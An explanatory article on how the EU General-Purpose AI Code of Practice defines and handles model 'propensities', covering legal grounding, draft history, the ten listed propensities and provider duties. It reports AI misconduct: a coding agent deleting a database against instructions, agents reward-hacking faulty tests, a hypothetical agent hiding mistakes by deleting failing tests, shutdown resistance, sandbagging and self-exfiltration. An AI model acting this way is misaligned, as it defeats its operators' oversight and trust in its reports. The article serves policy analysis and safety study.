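# Model propensities in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

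## What the term means and where it came from

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary European Union rulebook for companies that build general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini). Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced of these models. Companies that sign the chapter commit to finding and reducing the large-scale risks of their models. To do this, they have to look at what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities), and what its setting lets it do (its affordances).

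For example, suppose two customer-service models can each write a convincing lie when asked, and would get the same score on a test of lying skill, so they have the same capability. Both then receive a complaint about a late parcel and a record showing that it never left the warehouse. The first model tells the customer so. The second replies, one time in twenty, that the parcel is on its way, though nobody asked it to lie, so the two models differ in propensity. Affordances come from a model's surroundings. A clerk who reads every reply before it goes out would catch most of the lies, but all of them would reach customers if the model sent its own email.

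The final text of the chapter came out on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". It gives non-exhaustive lists of ten propensities, fourteen capabilities and thirteen "affordances and other systemic risk sources". Some subjects are on two lists. Deception is listed as a capability (the skill of deceiving people) and as a propensity (the tendency to use that skill). Autonomy is listed as a capability (the ability to work alone) and as an affordance (the absence of supervision).

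### The legal setting

The Code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

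Under Article 51, the stricter rules apply to models with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 obliges the providers of these models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including the sources of those risks. Article 56, on codes of practice, also mentions sources. Propensities came into the Code through these references to sources; Samwald and colleagues list them as potential sources of systemic risk.

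The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to capabilities and doesn't mention tendencies, but propensities are still relevant because they can combine with capabilities to create systemic risk. The Code's glossary defines a systemic risk source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors". For example, a habit of lying is a nuisance in a weak model but could be a systemic risk in a model that can run a company's finances, and that risk would still be specific to the model's high capability. Propensities also fit the Act's general definition of risk in Article 3(2), which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, since a propensity affects how likely the harm is while a capability mostly affects how severe it could be.

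According to Recital 110 of the Act, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and its reliability, fairness and security also influence them. (Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but they impose no duties of their own.) The recital also mentions control problems related to alignment with human intent, meaning whether a model does what people want. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, points to two further risks in the recital: harmful bias and discrimination, and harm to privacy. The Code's drafters introduced the word "propensity", which does not appear in Recital 110 or the two definitions above, but much of what they used it to cover was already in the law.

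Signing the Code is optional, but a company that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show by other means that it meets them. The London law firm RPC expected in *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models* (2024) that businesses following the Code would have a presumption of compliance. The final text is weaker, making adherence a way to demonstrate compliance but not "conclusive evidence" of it. By early August 2025, the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

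The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. From that date, the AI Office, the body within the Commission that supervises these models, enforces the Act through requests for information, access to models and recalls. A signatory's work on propensities therefore counts as evidence of whether it has met Article 55, but no article of the Act makes a bad propensity an offence in itself.

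### From alignment tests to propensity tests

The research behind the term slightly predates the law. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new class of safety tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper divided the tests into dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which check whether it has "the propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities".

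Deception is on their list of dangerous capabilities, and they describe it purely as a set of skills: constructing a believable falsehood, predicting how a lie will affect someone, keeping track of what to withhold. Whether a model uses those skills of its own accord is a matter for the alignment tests. Those should check whether a model

- pursues long-term goals of its own, different from those its developer or user gave it;
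- seeks power;
- resists being shut down;
- will collude with other AI systems against human interests;
- holds out against malicious users who want its dangerous capabilities.

The last item is a tendency one would like a model to have. The other four have recognisable descendants among the Code's propensities.

Shevlane and colleagues gave capability tests priority over propensity tests. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. A developer following this rule tests capabilities first. If the model is highly dangerous by this standard, the developer then needs evidence about its propensities as assurance before releasing it. That evidence can make a capable model look safer, but apparently harmless propensities don't justify skipping the capability tests.

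By September 2024, a survey of company research, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), used the split as the standard way to describe safety evaluations. Citing Sharkey and colleagues (2023), the survey added that affordances matter too, since a model with internet access can do more harm than the same model without it. Tests should therefore fit the conditions in which people will use the model. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) put capabilities and propensities under a single heading. It explained that testing for dangerous capabilities identifies the hazard, and that judging how likely those capabilities are to cause harm requires assessing the system's "propensities to use them".

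*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review from the French Center for AI Safety, treats what Shevlane's group had called alignment evaluation as a separate category named propensity evaluation. In its classification, capability tests measure what a model can do "when pushed to the limit", propensity tests measure how it behaves by default, and control tests check whether safety measures still hold when the model is trying to get around them. The review covers deception in two separate sections, as a capability and as a propensity. It lists long-term planning as a propensity, whereas Shevlane's group and the Code list it as a capability. Both placements make sense, because being able to plan a year ahead is different from being inclined to, so a behaviour's name alone doesn't determine its category.

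It is harder to say how much of this went directly into the Code. Two of Shevlane's co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, later helped lead the drafting, Bengio as chair of the working group on technical mitigations and Anderljung as a vice-chair of the one on governance. But the taxonomy of risks came under a third group, on risk assessment, which neither of them led. The drafters can't have taken the word "propensities" from Grey and Segerie's review, which appeared in May 2025, half a year after the word was first used in the Code.

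The Code's list is also broader than anything in the 2023 paper. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, and they treated bias and truthfulness as matters that existing tests already covered. The Code lists discriminatory bias, "hallucination" (stating invented things as fact) and unreliable performance as propensities. These entries are much closer to the reliability and fairness concerns of Recital 110 than to the literature on extreme risk. The list seems to draw on both sources, which explains some of its awkwardness.

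### How the wording changed between drafts

The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts wrote three drafts before the final text. They drew on 427 submissions to an opening consultation, then on 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). It already included most of the propensities in the final list. According to RPC's summary, the draft covered "dangerous model propensities", including misalignment with human intent and values, bias, and a lack of reliability and security. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin listed other sources of risk from the same draft: confabulation (hallucination), "goal-pursuing", resistance to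 goal modification, "power-seeking" and collusion between AI systems.

A month later, in December, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) dropped the word "dangerous". It defined propensities as "model characteristics beyond capabilities that may cause systemic risk", which it said encompass inclinations or tendencies. It did not explain the change for propensities specifically, but it did for capabilities. The change was meant to make clear that a capability is not a risk in itself, only something to consider when analysing risk, and that many of the listed capabilities are also useful. The same reasoning applies fairly well to propensities, since a tendency to pursue goals persistently is what makes a model good at long tasks.

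In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) cut the phrase "beyond capabilities", which had appeared in only one draft, and kept only "inclinations or tendencies". The final text has the same definition. The Code now distinguishes propensities from capabilities only by listing them separately. The link to systemic risk also moved from the definition to the sentence that introduces all the lists, so the definition alone covers any tendency, including harmless ones.

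The entries changed too. The table below shows the ones whose wording moved.

| Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent and values | Misalignment with human intent or values | Two entries, one for intent and one for values, the latter with disregard for fundamental rights as its example |
| Tendency to "deceive" | Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, with manipulation and deception as examples | As in the third draft |
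| Tendency to "hallucinate" | As in the second draft | Now also covers producing misinformation and obscuring sources |
| Lack of reliability and security | Lack of performance reliability | As in the third draft |
| "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification, and "power-seeking" | "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | As in the third draft |

Four entries kept the same wording from the second draft onwards: discriminatory bias, lawlessness, "colluding" with other AI systems, and mis-coordination or conflict with them. Lawlessness, the least familiar of these, roughly means acting without regard to the law. Neither law firm mentions it in its summary of the first draft, but both summaries are selective, so it is safest to conclude only that the term was in the Code by December 2024. The list had nine entries in the second and third drafts and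 ten in the final text, which divided misalignment in two.

That division completed a separation the third draft had begun by changing "and" to "or". With "and", a provider could have argued that the entry applied only if a model departed from both human intent and human values. A model that helps its user harass someone, for example, is aligned with that user's intent but misaligned with most people's values. The third draft made the same change to the entry on goals and power, so any one of its three behaviours is now enough for the entry to apply.

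The largest change of substance replaced "deceive" with a general class of behaviour that includes deception as one example. The new wording is very close to the 2023 phrase about a propensity to apply capabilities harmfully. Shevlane's group used that propensity to define the whole of alignment, and it is now one of ten entries. It overlaps with other entries, because a model that colludes or seeks power is presumably also deploying its capabilities in harmful ways.

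The word "harmful" narrows the entry on resistance to goal modification. The drafters gave no specific reason for it; in their note on the third draft, they mention only refinements and examples added for clarification. Plausibly, they wanted to exclude resistance that has a good reason. A model that keeps to its safety training when a user tries to talk it into abandoning that training is resisting goal modification, and this is close to what Shevlane's group wanted alignment tests to confirm. With the narrower wording, someone has to decide which resistance is harmful.

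The drafters were still moving items between categories in the third draft, four months before the final text. They removed security from the propensities altogether and listed a lack of infrastructure security among the affordances, where it belongs, since a poorly secured server is not a tendency of the model. They also moved scalability from the capabilities to the affordances, and the ability to handle images, audio and video from the affordances to the capabilities.

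The Code has since begun to influence research in turn. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, cite it as a reason to study propensities, and they like the word partly because it is less loaded than "alignment". They build on Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who define propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, including biases, style and personality-like traits. One of the four propensities they test is a preference for red over blue, which fits the Code's definition but is unlikely to concern regulators.

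## The ten listed propensities and the hard cases

Samwald and colleagues put their definition of propensities, as inclinations or tendencies "to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", in Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code. The Glossary defines neither "propensity" nor "capability". It does define "including", as a word that introduces a minimum and hints at further items, and it extends its definitions to grammatical variants such as "include". The ten entries that follow are therefore the least a signatory has to consider. Here they are, each with an example:

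1. misalignment with human intent: a coding assistant deletes a company's live database after its user told it to leave the data alone;
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights: a model helps an employer work out which staff are about to join a union;
3. a tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, such as manipulating or deceiving: a shopping assistant invents a deadline to hurry a customer;
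4. a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources: a model cites a court judgment that doesn't exist;
5. discriminatory bias: a model that assigns work to staff keeps giving the responsible jobs to men;
6. lack of performance reliability: an agent handles a refund correctly on Monday and botches an identical one on Tuesday;
7. lawlessness: an agent managing investments trades on confidential news of a merger;
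8. "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking": a model tries to talk its operators out of shutting it down;
9. "colluding" with other AI models or systems: two shops' pricing agents agree to keep prices high;
10. mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems: two coding agents keep undoing each other's changes.

An incident like the first example happened when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database against instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite it as a failure of reliability, which would put it under entry 6. Their other cases are an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent and illegal business advice from a New York City chatbot. The purchase could go under entry 1 or 6, and the advice under 4, 6 or 7.

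Lawlessness is the only entry that the list defines. It means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the model's position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. The drafters presumably used a person for comparison because a model has no legal duties of its own. A human fund manager who learned of a merger in confidence could not lawfully trade on it, so an AI agent that does so is lawless. The second half of the definition helps where no human comparison fits. For example, no person could read ten million private messages in an afternoon, but if a model does, the people who wrote them still have a legal interest in privacy.

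The word "reasonable" leaves room for honest mistakes. An agent that looks up a tax rule and misreads it has shown some regard for the law, but an agent that never checks the rule has shown none, even if its tax return happens to be right. An agent that makes an illegal trade because its user asked for one is also lawless, even though it is aligned with that user's intent.

### Could the model have done otherwise?

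The Code lists propensities and capabilities separately, but a given case can still be hard to classify. A workable test is whether the model could have done otherwise in that situation. If it couldn't, it lacked a capability, but if it could have and regularly doesn't, it has a propensity. Price-fixing agents are an easy case of a propensity because each could have set its own price.

Hallucination (entry 4) is harder to classify because the entry covers both a lack of capability and a propensity. Suppose someone asks a model when a minor bridge in Portugal opened. A model that never learned the date can't supply it, which is a lack of capability. But it may still be able to say that it doesn't know, and if it states a year despite having grounds for doubt, it shows a propensity.

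Researchers can measure how much a model knows separately from how often it hallucinates. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, 38.8% of answers matched the facts for both of the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often. Among current models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

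Models guess partly because most tests reward it. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, points out that a guess is sometimes right but an abstention never is. Models can keep guessing even when a test lets them abstain. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option, but most models still picked a wrong answer. Some may have lacked the medical knowledge to notice that the right answer was missing. If so, they had no reason for doubt, and the failure was again one of capability.

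Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, describe a procedure for answering a very similar question. When a model gets something wrong, they ask again in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and settings but adding no information. If any version produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge, and they call the error a "semantic illusion". If no version does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". They don't count the remaining cases, where the model never gets the answer right but admits uncertainty at least once, as hallucinations. These cases may be the most telling for the Code, since they include those where a model states a falsehood when asked plainly but admits ignorance when invited to.

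The label depends on how many paraphrases are tried. An extra paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so "could not have done otherwise" means only "did not in the versions tried". The labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. The distinction also affects the choice of remedy, because existing methods corrected semantic illusions far more effectively than confabulations, which probably need new information or retraining. The Code's drafters are not alone in conflating these concepts. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, and 23 said that research should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had.

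"Lack of performance reliability" is hard to classify for a different reason. An agent that succeeds on seven of ten identical attempts could presumably have succeeded on the other three, so its failures don't look like a lack of capability. Rabanser and colleagues also treat reliability as independent of capability, and found across 15 models that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. But it is also odd to call three scattered failures a tendency.

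*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe the oddity by splitting a model's errors into bias and variance. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question shows bias, and one that chooses differently each time shows variance. Bias is an inclination in the ordinary sense, whereas variance is closer to having no settled inclination. In the paper's experiments, mostly on models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer.

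So the test needs a second condition, that the model tends towards the behaviour. An agent that habitually skips the last check on its work meets both conditions. One that fails at random meets only the first, and one that always fails because the task is beyond it meets neither. All three lack performance reliability, which the Code treats as a single entry. The word "patterns" in its definition may be broad enough to cover an erratic pattern, but a provider still has to identify the kind of failure before it can fix it.

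### Causes, behaviours and judgements

The entries also describe things at different levels. Colluding is a behaviour, so an auditor who has the messages between two pricing agents can say whether they colluded and how often. Misalignment with human intent or values could be the cause of that behaviour, if the agents collude because they are pursuing a goal nobody gave them. It could equally be a summary of many behaviours, or a judgement on one behaviour whose cause nobody knows. The drafters seem to treat it as a cause in Appendix 1.4, where they write that risks of losing control of a model "may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values" and list deception and power-seeking as other sources.

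Because of this mixture, a single incident can fall under five of the ten listed propensities. If two pricing agents fix prices against their owners' wishes, they collude, break competition law, use their capabilities harmfully, and depart from both human intent and human values.

One response is to read the list as covering only behaviour. The definition supports this reading because it refers to tendencies "to exhibit" something. A provider and the AI Office can also both observe and count behaviour, whereas methods for reading a model's values from its internals are much less settled. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working draft from early 2024, makes a similar distinction. It classes tests of alignment in actions as propensity evaluations and puts tests of alignment in values in a separate category, motivation evaluations.

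One argument for a broad reading, which includes a model's goals and values, is that entries 1 and 2 would add little if they were only about behaviour, because much of what they cover already falls under other entries. Another is that, under recital (i) of the Code, signatories should interpret the text in light of its purpose and resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by considering the probability and severity of harm. The causes of a model's behaviour affect that probability. For example, two models might each decline to collude in a thousand tests, one because it avoids harming customers and the other because it has detected that it is being tested. The second would be much more dangerous despite having the same test record.

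That example is a good reason to investigate causes, but a propensity need not be a hidden motive. A tendency already includes what a model would do in untested situations, so the second model has a propensity to collude when unobserved. On this reading, every propensity is a propensity to behave in some way, and evidence about goals counts because it helps predict behaviour. This reading seems to fit the Code's wording best, though the Code doesn't settle the matter. The Signatory Taskforce could provide an agreed reading. The AI Office chairs this body, which exists to make the Code's application coherent, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

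### Deception without intent

The drafters did settle that deception requires no intent to mislead, since the Glossary defines it as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition also lists behaviours that serve a goal by evading oversight, such as detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. These are only examples, so other behaviours can count as deception without serving a goal.

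Glossary definitions extend to grammatical variants, so "deceive" should have the same meaning as a capability in Appendix 1.3.1 and as a propensity in Appendix 1.3.2. This gives strange results for a model that picked up a medical myth in training and repeats it to everyone who asks. The model deceives, because it systematically produces false beliefs. The same behaviour is also misinformation under entry 4. And if the model has no reason to doubt the myth, then under the could-have-done-otherwise test the problem is a lack of knowledge, which is a matter of capability.

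*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* avoids this by using more terms. It defines "deceptivity" as a propensity to mislead intentionally, and honesty as a propensity to express one's true beliefs and actual level of certainty. Truthfulness ordinarily requires both honesty and knowledge. The model that believes the medical myth would be honest but untruthful, and training it to be more candid would not make it more truthful.

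Leaving out intent does have a practical advantage, because a regulator need not prove what a model meant. The customer-service model that falsely tells people their parcels are on the way deceives them whether or not anything inside it resembles a wish to mislead. But the definition then relies heavily on the word "systematically" to separate deception from occasional error. That sensible restriction might also exclude a single calculated lie to a head of state, which could do more damage than a myth repeated a thousand times.

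### What has the propensity?

A tendency could belong to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), to a particular version with its own fine-tuning and tools, or to a whole system, including its instructions and the other agents it works with. According to the Glossary, one model can have many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Two versions with the same weights can therefore have different propensities. Under the Glossary, "model" refers to whichever versions the context requires. In risk assessment, this generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced ones with few or no safeguards, while in comparisons between models it means a single version.

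The system around a model is harder to classify. Recital (b) limits the chapter to models rather than AI systems, but also asks signatories to consider the system architecture and other software around a model as far as they can foresee them. The company Hugging Face argued in *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the first draft, that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context to be evaluated meaningfully at the level of the model. Other agents are a particularly awkward kind of context. The Code lists colluding and conflict with them as propensities, but "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" as an affordance.

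*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much that affordance can matter. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one wrong test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

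These agents could always have reported the faulty test instead, so their cheating shows a propensity. The best fit on the list is misalignment with human intent. "Colluding" fits poorly because the agents were copying and had not agreed on anything. In another experiment, a chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference.

It is less clear whether the propensity belongs to the model or to its setting. Several of Vaid's results point to the setting. The weights never changed, but a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%, so most of the effect disappeared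 without the original conversation.

Other results suggest that cheating depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while most agents running on OpenAI's models cheated in the same position. Capability may also play a part, because an agent that sees a teammate's cheat learns how to cheat as well as that cheating is permitted. Showing lone agents a working cheat, with no author or approval attached, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

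Group influence can also build on a leaning that an agent already has. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board. They probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and that leaning may have made them easier to influence.

A propensity is best understood as belonging to a model version under stated conditions. Both 7% and 94% are correct figures for the same weights, but neither means much without a description of what the agents could see. A provider that reported only the 7% figure would be accurate about lone agents and badly misleading about teams. This also makes the Code's division seem less strange, since the affordance list covers the presence of other agents and the propensity list covers how a given version responds to them.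 The Code has no entry for being easily led by other agents, which is the tendency that Vaid found.

### A neutral definition and ten faults

The definition also covers harmless tendencies, such as courtesy, caution and a habit of asking before deleting things, but every propensity on the list is a fault. The battery of 28 propensities that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 is closer to the neutral sense of the word. It includes risk aversion, altruism, cooperativeness and competitiveness, most of which are good or bad only in relation to a task.

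The drafters use "propensity" in the neutral sense in one place. Their list of affordances includes inappropriate use of a model, such as using it for applications that "do not match its capabilities or propensities". For example, a tendency to invent things suits a model that writes fiction but not one that summarises medical records.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that too little of a propensity can usually do as much harm as too much, which is easy to miss in a list of faults. An agent with no aversion to risk is reckless, for example, while one with a great deal of it never acts. Hallucination has a similar trade-off. GPT-5 Mini declined to answer about half the questions on *KGHaluBench*, which reduces invented answers but severely limits its usefulness. Entry 4 gives a provider no reason to avoid this, and the list could count a model that refuses half of what people ask only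 as unreliable, if at all.

Romero and colleagues consider "alignment" a more loaded term than "propensity". Calling a model misaligned means judging that it departs from some standard, and people can disagree about whose standard to use. With "propensity", they can first agree on how often a model does something and then argue about whether it should. The Code's definition has this advantage, but some of it is lost in the first two listed propensities, because a provider must decide what humans intend or value before it can say whether a model has them.

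## What providers must do about propensities

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing to release a coding agent called Heron 2. It scores the same as its predecessor, Heron 1, on every test of skill, but it hides one in ten of its mistakes, for example by deleting a failing test and reporting that all tests pass. Heron 1 hid about one in a hundred. The company's duties under the Code start before release and continue for as long as the model is on the market.

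### From identifying risks to reducing them

The company first has to identify the systemic risks that stem from Heron 2. Under Measure 2.1, it lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then analyses the nature and sources of each to decide which are systemic. Heron 2's habit of hiding mistakes is one source of risk to consider. The company must also include four "specified" risks, whatever its own analysis finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code names deception as a possible source of loss of control, so Heron 2's habit is relevant to that risk. Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios. In one, Heron 2 might accidentally disable a safety check on a client's servers and conceal the mistake, so staff keep trusting a check that no longer runs.

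Measure 3.2 next requires the company to evaluate the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Read literally, "and/or" would let the company test only capabilities, which would reveal no difference between the two Herons. But the methods must be appropriate for the risk, and they must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviours. Measure 3.4 also requires the company to estimate the probability of harm, and a tenfold rise in concealment could change that estimate a great deal. A company might reasonably skip propensity tests when assessing help with chemical weapons, where a malicious user supplies the bad intention, but it would struggle to justify skipping them for loss of control.

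If the company finds a risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars it from going ahead until it has reduced and reassessed the risk. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, but only the first mentions propensities. It suggests filtering out training data that might produce "undesirable model propensities such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before answering, and it is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Heron 2 may have learned its habit from transcripts in which an agent silenced an error and then wrote that it had fixed the bug. The company could remove those transcripts, train the model to admit mistakes, or have a second model check its reports.

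However, training on undesirable behaviour can make later instances of it harder to identify. Measure 7.3 gives this as an example of the limits of mitigations, which the company must describe. Heron 2 might learn to hide its mistakes better, so that the measured rate would fall while the real one stayed the same.

Measure 3.5 requires the company to monitor the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties and monitoring of hidden chains of thought. The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version of Heron 2 and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, along with any available chains of thought. The chains of thought could be essential, because an evaluator who saw only Heron 2's final report would read that all tests had passed.

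### The Model Report and the model specification

The company sends its findings to the AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, it must describe the model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances" and how these differ from those of its other models on the market, so the rise in hidden mistakes belongs in the report. Under Measure 7.3, the company adds all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities.

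Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The measure lists a material change in the model's propensities as one example. If further training made Heron 2 hide a quarter of its mistakes, the company would have to reassess the risks and update the report before releasing that version. The company must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. One exception is for models whose capabilities, propensities and/or affordances have not changed.

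The Model Report must also contain a model specification, which describes how the company intends the model to behave. Under Measure 7.1(4), this covers the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise them, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation starts). Heron 2's specification might require it to report mistakes promptly, but the model could still hide one in ten, because a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can differ from its specification.

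A model specification gives a company a baseline for spotting problematic behaviour, as Chan (2026) points out in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it flattered users, contrary to the company's stated intentions. A specification also makes "misalignment with human intent" easier to judge, at least where the intent is the developer's.

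This only works if the specification is detailed enough. "Be honest" doesn't settle whether Heron 2 must disclose a mistake nobody asked about. Chan argues that the Code requires the specification to explain how the model should handle significant conflicts between principles, and to include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's specification for Claude, for instance, had no principles on autonomy, which could matter for loss of control. Chan also thinks companies must provide the system prompts for all their own products that use the model. This seems right, since changing the prompt can change the model's propensities.

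### Where capabilities count for more

Propensities have a smaller role in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, the company must set measurable risk tiers, which Measure 4.1 says must be defined by capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities. If one tier covers agents that can run a week-long engineering project alone, both Herons could fall into it despite their different habits. The company could add a second condition, such as hiding more than 2% of mistakes, but it doesn't have to. It still can't ignore the habit, because its final decision must take into account everything it learned in its risk analysis.

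The Code also gives capabilities more weight than propensities when a company claims that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. A company that establishes this is exempt from several duties, including external evaluation and, if the claim holds for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates. Under Appendix 2.2, the new model must introduce no materially different risk scenario and must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. The drafters must have had capability benchmarks in mind, since a lower score on an honesty test would normally be a bad sign. For propensities, the Code requires only that no "known differences" could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

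A company that has measured Heron 2's concealment knows of such a difference and would probably have to give up the exemption. A company could therefore save itself work by not measuring concealment, since it may then know of no difference. The Code limits this advantage by also requiring the company to have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

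Commitment 6 exempts providers from its security duties for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption doesn't mention propensities. Considering only capabilities makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But the security measures also guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems or sabotaging its training, and those risks depend partly on what the model is inclined to do.

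Capabilities deserve priority because a capability test can set an upper limit on the harm a model could do. If a model can't design a dangerous virus even with expert help, its propensities hardly matter for that risk. A good propensity, by contrast, holds only under certain conditions. In Vaid's experiments, adding a single sentence made many more lone agents cheat, and a customer who can fine-tune a model may be able to train away its good propensities entirely.

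But a model that deliberately underperforms on a test will look less capable than it is, making the ceiling unreliable. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model was trying to do well, which is itself a matter of propensity. Once a model is clearly capable of causing serious harm, the ceiling no longer offers reassurance.

### Can a common fault create a systemic risk?

Article 3(65) of the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. This raises a question about propensities that weaker models share. One could argue that they never create systemic risks, as follows:

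1. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. A risk that weaker models pose to the same degree is not specific to those capabilities.
3. Weaker models have some propensities to the same degree as the most advanced ones.
4. So the risks that arise from those propensities are not systemic.

The first premise comes from the Act, and the Code repeats it as an essential characteristic of systemic risk. The second is a natural reading of "specific to", and the third is surely true of some propensities. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise is about risks and the third is about propensities. The same propensity can cause far more harm in a more capable model. The argument needs a further premise that the harm is equally likely and severe however capable the model is.

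That premise is false for Heron 2, and the dispute matters little for the four specified risks because signatories must always identify them. The premise is more plausible for discrimination. An old model without advanced skills could mark down women's job applications just as badly as a new one, so on a narrow reading of the Act this risk is not systemic.

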